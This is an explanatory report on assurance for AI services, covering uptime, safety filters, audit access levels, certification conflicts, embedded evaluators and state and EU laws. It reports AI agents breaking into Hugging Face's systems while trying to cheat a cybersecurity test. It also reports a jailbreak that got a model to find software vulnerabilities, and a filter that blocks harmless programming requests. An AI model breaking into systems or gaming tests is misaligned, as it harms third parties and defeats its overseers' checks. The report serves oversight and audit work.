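A good uptime record is evidence about a provider's operations. The provider needs spare computing capacity to keep answers fast at the busiest hour. Staying within 43.2 minutes of downtime a month also requires automatic alarms, cautious releases and engineers who can reverse a bad change at any hour.

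Google's February outage shows how little time a 99.9 percent uptime target allows. An alarm alerted engineers 17 minutes after the trouble began, and that delay alone would have used 39 percent of the month's permitted downtime. The engineers then found the faulty change, reversed it and added capacity. The same skills would help a provider withdraw a harmful model or restore a broken safety filter. But the provider has to notice the harm first, and the faults in Claude's answers went undiagnosed for weeks because no alarm was set up to detect them.

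A provider's uptime and latency commitments are weaker evidence than its past performance. If missing a target usually means only a 10 percent credit for customers who claim it, a provider may find it cheaper to miss the target occasionally than to pay for spare capacity. A buyer should ask for the uptime and speed achieved in each of the past 12 months, along with the incident reports. A certifier could check those figures against the raw logs and publish them on the certificate instead of just the commitment.

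### When an outage is dangerous

Availability is a safety matter when an AI's failure to answer can harm people. Suppose a hospital uses the example provider's model to sort 6,000 patient messages a day and move the urgent ones to the front. In a 43-minute outage, about 180 messages would arrive unsorted. If 1 percent of them are urgent, about two patients with urgent messages would be waiting in an ordinary queue.

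The hospital's risk depends on details that a monthly uptime percentage leaves out. Forty-three one-minute outages would hardly matter if the software retried automatically, but a single 43-minute outage might matter. In either case, staff who can sort the messages by hand would reduce the danger, provided the system warns them that it has stopped.

The hospital also relies on more than the model. If its network, its software supplier and the model provider each achieve 99.9 percent uptime, and their failures never coincide, the whole chain could be down for about 130 minutes a month. Outages can spread in ways customers don't expect. Google's February outage disrupted the AI agent in the company's own customer support, where some customers might have gone for help.

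A hospital should treat uptime as part of its safety assessment, with a limit on the length of a single outage and a rehearsed fallback. For a service that writes advertising copy, 43 minutes of downtime would be a nuisance. A provider that serves both can't tell from its uptime figure how much harm an outage did.

### Safety filters and speed

A speed target can give a provider a reason to choose a weaker safety filter, because filters take time to run. Suppose the example provider's model writes a 500-token answer at 60 tokens a second, which takes 8.3 seconds. If a filter checks the complete answer before the customer sees it and needs one more second, the effective speed is about 54 tokens a second. A more thorough filter that needs two seconds would lower it to about 48, below the target.

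The strength of this reason depends on how the contract defines speed. Under Google's definition, measurement starts at the first visible token, so a filter that checks the customer's prompt before the answer starts does not affect the measured speed. A scheme could use a similar definition and report the wait before that token separately, without setting a target that penalises the filter.

A filter failure can also take the whole service down. The February outage began when Google changed the settings of a safety-filtering service that supports all Gemini models. The filtering service lost capacity, and customers received errors. Another provider whose filter failed could protect its uptime by letting answers through unfiltered. A scheme could remove this incentive by counting every minute without the required filters as downtime.

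A more cautious filter can give customers less of what they paid for without changing uptime. In June 2026 Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 that blocks a reported way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, and Anthropic notifies the user. A server log would presumably record these answers as successes.

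### Withdrawing a model

A provider that withdraws a dangerous model misses its uptime target, just as the bank would by taking its assistant offline. Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, were unavailable for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of a government order, not a technical failure or a voluntary recall. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic under export controls to keep the models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the same account of the cause.

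The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without anyone having to get around safeguards. Whether the models were dangerous enough to withdraw is therefore disputed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

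Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the model was available for less than 40 percent of its first 30 days. Under a 99.9 percent commitment without exclusions, the suspension would have lasted about 600 times the allowed monthly downtime. Microsoft's exclusion for government action would probably have covered a case like this, and Google's exclusion for causes beyond its control might have too.

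It is less clear whether a voluntary withdrawal counts as downtime. Neither Microsoft's general limitations nor Google's exclusions mention a provider that withdraws a model after finding it dangerous. Under Google's terms, the result might depend on which error code the server returns for the missing model. The example certificate has no exclusions, so a provider that rightly withdrew a model would miss its uptime commitment. The credits would matter little next to the lost sales, but if the provider could also lose its certificate, it would have another reason to keep a model running despite doubts about its safety.

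Status page labels don't reliably show how serious a withdrawal was. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice with the label "Minor". IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) has the label "Major" for a July billing error that made Fable 5 unavailable for about an hour.

A scheme could exclude safety withdrawals from the uptime target and report their length separately. Providers might then report ordinary outages as safety withdrawals, so the scheme should require a dated record of each decision to withdraw a model and the finding behind it, for the auditor to examine. Customers would still need a substitute while the model was unavailable. In June 2026, customers could use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover.

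A withdrawal also has to reach every company that sells access to the model. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions. A certifier could ask a provider to rehearse a withdrawal and record how long each platform takes.

### Targets for harmful and wrong answers

Providers would close some of these gaps if they also committed to targets for behaviour, such as a maximum rate of harmful or wrong answers, measured on live traffic every month. Microsoft's agreement is a precedent, with an appendix on service levels for virus detection, spam effectiveness and false positives.

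Percentages that sound strict for uptime can be very lax for behaviour. With 10 million requests a day, a 99.9 percent target permits 10,000 failures a day. That might be acceptable if each failure gave a wrong opening time for a bank branch, but it would be unacceptable if each gave a dangerous drug dose.

Behaviour is also much harder to measure than uptime, because someone has to grade the answers and usually grades only a sample. Suppose the auditor grades 3,000 random answers a month and the provider fails if more than three are bad. A provider whose true rate of bad answers is exactly 0.1 percent would fail in about 35 percent of months by chance, while one with twice that rate would pass in about 15 percent. Pooling several months would reduce these errors but delay any warning.

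Anthropic's two reports support monitoring live answers but also show how hard it is. After the faults of 2025, the company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems. The following spring, its evaluations still failed at first to reproduce the problems with Claude Code, though those problems arose in the product around the models rather than in the API.

### Who labels the failures

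The provider knows its system best, but it has a reason to under-report failures because it may lose money or its certificate for each one it records. Customers who receive a credit for each failure may report answers that merely disappointed them. A contract could let an independent grader decide which answers count as failures, using written definitions and a random sample of conversations, with a second grader for doubtful cases. The graders would need permission to read those conversations, which might contain medical or financial details.

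User complaints reveal only some faults. They helped Anthropic find the faults in both cases, because people notice when a programming tool starts losing earlier context. But a customer who asks for help with fraud and gets it has no reason to complain, and a patient may not realise that a confident answer about a drug is wrong.

Automatic graders can read far more answers than people can, but at high volume even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day at the example provider's volume. Those would use up the whole allowance under a 99.9 percent target, even if the model gave no harmful answers. Human reviewers could remove the false alarms, but checking a day's alarms at one minute each would take about 167 hours.

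### Separate limits for minor and catastrophic harm

A single allowance for all failures lets a provider make up for a few terrible answers with many harmless ones. Weighting failures by severity does not solve this. Suppose a minor error counts as one point, a catastrophic one counts as 1,000, and the provider is allowed 10,000 points a day. The provider could then give ten catastrophic answers a day and stay within the allowance, as long as nothing else went wrong. To rule out even one, the weight would have to exceed the whole allowance, which amounts to banning catastrophic answers.

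A clearer approach is to set a limit for each level of harm. The limits below are invented.

| Level of harm | Example | Limit | Failures allowed a day | Clean random answers needed to support the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong opening time | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| Serious | A dangerous drug dose | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 300,000 |
| Catastrophic | Usable help with a biological weapon | None allowed | 0 | No sample is large enough |

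A person grading one answer a minute would need 50 hours to check 3,000 answers and 5,000 hours to check 300,000. For serious harms, auditors would therefore do better to concentrate on the riskiest types of request, such as questions about medicines, than to sample all traffic evenly.

For catastrophic harm, a target for how the provider responds is more practical than a target for how often the harm occurs. The provider could commit to investigating every credible report within a set time and to blocking or withdrawing the model once someone confirms the danger. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Under their proposal, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to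 find.

For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying protections immediately after confirming the severity. A certificate would need to replace "immediately" with a specific time limit. If the example provider took one hour, the model would answer about 417,000 more requests before the protections began.

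## Who does the checking, and with what access

An auditor could fill many of the gaps in the example certificate, for instance by counting the failures below the critical grade or by asking whether the provider had failed earlier test runs. How much the auditor finds out depends on what the provider lets them see. The audit helps a buyer only if the auditor also knows what to look for and is free to report bad news.

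### What each kind of access can establish

For each kind of access, the table gives one claim about the example provider that an auditor could verify and one that the auditor could not.

| Access | The auditor can verify that | The auditor cannot verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The transparency report gives test and failure counts for the version now on sale | The testers really recorded those counts |
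| An ordinary customer account | The service refuses a given list of fraud requests today | The model would still refuse them if the filters failed |
| A version without safeguards | The filters, rather than the model, stop most of the harmful answers | The filters are always on for every customer |
| Internal records and staff interviews | The manager who approved the release had seen the test results | The provider handed over every relevant record |
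| Continuous presence | Changes since the last audit went through the required safety review | Nobody is deliberately hiding a system from the auditor |

An auditor who can test a version without safeguards can tell whether a clean result comes from the model or from its filters. Suppose the example provider's model gives harmful answers to 300 of the 3,000 test prompts with its filters off, and to none with them on. A customer would see only the clean result. The auditor would know that the filters had stopped about 300 harmful answers and could still be missing up to 1 percent of such answers, and that if the filters failed, customers would be using a model that fails one test in ten.

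Records and interviews show how a company made its decisions, but the auditor has to trust that the records are complete. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Both organisations praised the access they eventually got, but less experienced investigators might not have noticed the gaps.

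An auditor who works inside the company all year can see what happens between formal audits. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators can watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. They might notice that a filter had been weakened, even if engineers restored it before the next quarterly test.

More access does not make the tests more reliable, because an auditor with full access to a model still has to choose the prompts and the scoring rule. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it very difficult to ensure that results are very informative beyond the specific settings tested.

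### Four levels of assurance

A buyer needs a short way to tell how much an auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for one. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. Two of his many co-authors work for AIUC, which sells certification and could benefit if audits became standard. AIUC has also reportedly helped to fund AVERI.

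Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. It excludes companies that only deploy someone else's model and most questions about models with public weights.

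The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical duration | Main access | Confidence in the conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; selected internal documents | No glaring problems in what the auditor examined, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
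| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | The auditor would probably have found negligence or selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and relevant staff; automated monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Several million dollars a year |
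| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on computing hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditors | Several million dollars a year |

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could find at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. If certificates start to carry these levels, sellers will be tempted to present a high level as a safety grade, much as some already present a management-system certificate as if it certified a product.

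For buyers, the most important difference at present is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that the audited model is the one customers get, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. Auditors at AAL-2 could discover that the company had published only its best results, but they would probably miss a training run it had kept secret.

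The example certificate omits the testers' level of access. If they used only an ordinary customer account, their work would not qualify even for AAL-1, however many prompts they sent.

Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

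The hardest problem at the upper levels is establishing that the evidence is complete. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms-control treaty verification, with tamper-evident logs and an accounting of how the company's chips have been used. They accept that an unforeseen evasion technique could still succeed.

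### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. They are worried about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. They describe four:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier one, perhaps an internal research model with wide permissions, goes unexamined.
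- The company changes its filters, instructions or tools after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out step by step as an agent.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights are not. A thief could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in, which happened after the proposal appeared, supports the case for wider audits. The agents that broke in were OpenAI's own and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An auditor who tested only the products on sale would have had no reason to look at that test or the machines it ran on.

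The conclusion of a company-wide audit can be too general to use. A bank that learns that a developer manages risk well still does not know whether the assistant will issue a refund it shouldn't. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want their audits used alongside separate assessments of how a system behaves in a particular setting. For the example provider, a buyer would want both the 3,000 tests and an audit of the organisation that ran them.

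### How far practice falls short

As of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as Brundage and colleagues define it did not exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, usually looked at a system only once, and depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

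The paper is not quite consistent here, because it also counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's reviews at least show what such work involves. METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for its review of a 2025 pilot report. The evidence for a later review included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is well beyond what a customer could see, but it is largely what the company wrote or said about itself.

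### Cost, confidentiality and the shortage of auditors

An audit costs a small provider more per request than a large one. A $1 million annual audit would add about 27 cents per 1,000 requests for the example provider, but about 27 cents per request for a company that handles 10,000 requests a day. Brundage and colleagues reply that lower levels of assurance suit lower risks and that automation may reduce the price. They also concede that careful companies will be at a disadvantage if their rivals skip audits.

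They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the one for AAL-4 looks low because it has to cover several teams and hardware inspections. By comparison, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for evaluating AI from inside the company.

Confidentiality is the companies' main objection. A leaked training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and auditors who hold such secrets become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

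Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting a company's secrets during an audit with arrangements used in other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises, use monitored, company-issued laptops, and divide the material so that only a few people see the most sensitive parts. Companies preparing a merger already use such "clean teams" to examine each other's secrets. Auditors also need to keep their tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

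Secrecy can also weaken the published result. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to speed up too.

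The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk are missing. McCandlish's second reason is serious, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on METR's word. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that another auditor with access to the full report should be able to reproduce its key steps.

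The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. BSI writes that the market lacks qualified AI auditors, although hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance. AI developers provide many of these services themselves, so the assurance may not be independent. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and letting large audit firms hire specialists as subcontractors. They note that many experts own shares in AI companies, and would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit.

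Even a well-staffed firm could struggle to stay independent. In other fields, a client that pays more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. Under a 10 percent limit, a firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold unless auditing firms also find other work.

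### AIUC's several roles

Conflicts of interest are easiest to see in AIUC-1. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the scheme's most consequential structural problem. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

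AIUC could lose a certification customer, and perhaps an insurance customer, if its standard is strict or the applicant fails a test. An outside auditor assesses the controls, but the applicant chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, and he sees the same pressure here. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements, so a buyer should ask what testing supports those documents.

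Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis because an agency that rated harshly risked losing business to a more generous one. Under AIUC-1, the company being examined also pays, and it can choose its auditor. The comparison is imperfect because only AIUC issues the certificate, so a vendor that fails cannot get the same one elsewhere. The vendor could still turn to a rival scheme, which AIUC has a reason to prevent.

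AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. An underwriting company can design and sell policies while other insurers carry all or most of the losses. In that case, the company would mainly lose future business if it issued a bad certificate.

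Whether AIUC gains financially from certifying a faulty agent depends on how much of the expected loss it carries. Suppose, using invented figures, that it earned $50,000 for certifying an agent whose faults add 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If AIUC carried all of the added risk, its expected loss would be $300,000 a year, far more than the fee. If it carried a tenth, its expected loss would be $30,000 a year, and it could expect to come out $20,000 ahead in the first year, before counting any premium.

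Even an insurer that bears every insured loss has limited reasons to be strict. It can charge more for a risky agent instead of refusing to certify it. It also pays only when the policy covers a harm and someone files a claim. A customer who never learns that an agent leaked her data won't file one. A buyer should ask AIUC what share of the losses it bears and whether the agent in question is insured at all.

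AIUC-1 would also have trouble meeting the independence standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even though two of the paper's co-authors are from AIUC. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting, whereas AIUC helps applicants close gaps before it tests them. They also argue that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result, and that even this rule is not enough when the client can choose a different auditor next time. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

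### Who qualifies the auditors

Announcements about AIUC-1 make it hard to tell who approves its auditors. In a news release, Schellman calls itself the first "accredited auditor" for the scheme, though in the text it describes itself as an "authorized" auditor. It also mentions its accreditation by ANAB, the American board that accredits certifiers. The release links that accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001, but a reader could easily conclude that ANAB had approved Schellman for AIUC-1.

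Zeltser states that AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Sensiba has announced a provisional accreditation that will become full after a "witness audit", in which an assessor watches the firm carry out a real audit. Its announcement refers to AIUC-1's own standards and names no outside board, which supports Zeltser's account. A witness audit is a sensible check, but the organisation that approves the auditors also depends on them to make its certificates credible.

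ISO/IEC 42001 separates the parties more, because an outside body, such as ANAB or its British counterpart UKAS, approves the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for certifiers. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* explains that it adds AI-specific requirements on competence, impartiality and audit length to the general standard for bodies that audit management systems. The rule on length matters because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to cut the price of an audit is to shorten it.

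Individual auditors can be certified too. In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB (2026), a training and certification company, to certify people as lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. PECB says it is the first body worldwide with this accreditation.

All these credentials are for auditing management systems. Their holders may never have found a jailbreak, though a skilled attacker may also not know how to judge a company's release procedure. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for fields such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and the evaluation of capabilities. A scheme could also test red teams by giving them a model with planted faults and counting how many they find. A buyer would learn more about a team's red-team work from a result such as 18 out of 20 than from a course certificate.

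Auditors also need oversight after they qualify. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal, oversees the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to repeat an audit using the same access and to revoke an auditor's credentials. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If two competent teams often disagree, a buyer should put less weight on either one's certificate.

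### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". The companies have since carried out these promises to different degrees.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for the work and, according to Tom's Guide, already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's relationship with Accenture falls short of that standard, although Accenture's wide experience of how businesses use AI may be valuable.

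The right to publish was in dispute from the start. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. METR and Redwood Research had already said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident, so a company can influence a report without vetoing it.

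On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, who can publish without prior approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of independent evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may also publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

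OpenAI announced its first group on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
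- Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI differ most in whom the evaluators can talk to.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
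| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and other material for agreed questions |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Open discussion with pre-approved employees; OpenAI has to be involved in substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No prior approval; removals limited to narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
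| Explaining what is missing | METR may describe the removals and give its opinion of them | Apollo Research may explain how removals affect its conclusions |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who considers the access OpenAI gives assessors far short of an employee's. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and she thinks only two of the four organisations are allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

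According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no records might never reach them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

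Employees may also hesitate to talk. Before naming its assessors, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two will be less open with auditors, and auditors will learn little from interviewing employees who are afraid to talk.

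The teams are small for the task. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He would treat the findings as those of a pilot, which seems fair. OpenAI and Apollo Research also describe their own arrangement as a pilot.

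METR's access at Anthropic resembles parts of AAL-3, but that level also requires several auditors, an engagement of several years and the authority to examine anything. METR does better on payment because it is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, although Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI's assessments are narrower and are probably closer to AAL-2 on the questions they cover.

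None of these evaluators certifies a product, and their reports will not cover a bank's own assistant, even if it runs on a model rented from either company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, while Apollo Research's lasts four months. If both began when they were announced, Transluce will finish in late December 2026 and Apollo Research in mid-March 2027, and their findings will be published later.

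## What laws, buyers and insurers build on a certificate

When a law, contract or insurance policy refers to a certificate, the certificate may satisfy a legal duty, create a presumption of compliance or a defence in court, meet a buyer's condition, or change the price of insurance. These effects are separate, so a provider can meet a duty to undergo an audit and still have no protection when its model injures somebody.

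### Illinois: a duty to undergo an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its law, SB 315, goes further in this respect than earlier laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

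The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the duty on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only serves another developer's model does not have this duty, even if it handles 10 million requests a day.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and issued a transparency report with each new model. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them. The developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could find that it fully complied with a weak one.

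Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the model or require the auditor to test it, so an audit might comply without any red-team testing. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days, which is more than most certificate holders publish.

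Suppose the auditor reports compliance without noticing that the developer skipped a test its framework requires. The developer has met its duty to have an audit, but the favourable report does not excuse the skipped test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. The Act's civil penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who make mistakes. Injured people cannot sue under the Act, but it preserves their rights under other laws.

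### California: evidence, but no shield

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, says the law establishes independent evaluations that help keep AI safe. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers may then hire these organizations, but the law does not require any developer to have an independent evaluation.

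An applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers them alongside existing standards. A designated organisation may charge the developer market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation has no legal right of access, so it sees only what the developer agrees to show. The agency must set up procedures for suspending organisations over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor records.

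In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a patient sues the example provider over a dangerous drug dose. The provider could cite such an audit, and the patient could reply that the auditor never tested medical questions. The provision applies whether or not the provider passed the audit, so bad findings might help the patient.

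The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor must pay a fee and describe its business and methods, but the state does not examine its competence. The state must also publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore much weaker evidence of an auditor's competence than accreditation.

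The law sets stricter rules for the audits themselves. Auditors may not examine systems or controls that they materially designed or put in place for the client, which could be a problem for a body that helps applicants close gaps and then tests them. Auditors must also report any material gaps in their access. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted text bars this only during the audit.

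AB 1405 will not cover many private certificates, because it applies only to audits that assess controls necessary for compliance with state law. A red-team test that a provider commissions to win customers probably does not qualify. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry and refer the case for enforcement, but the law gives clients no legal protection for passing an audit.

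### The EU: a code now, a presumption later

The EU's AI Act does not require an outside certificate for general-purpose models. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

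The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model through its interface or source code. This is a stronger right than an Illinois auditor has, but the Commission chooses when to use it, while the Illinois audit happens every year.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard adopted for this purpose. Only compliance with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties the standard covers.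 A private certificate such as AIUC-1 neither demonstrates compliance nor creates this presumption.

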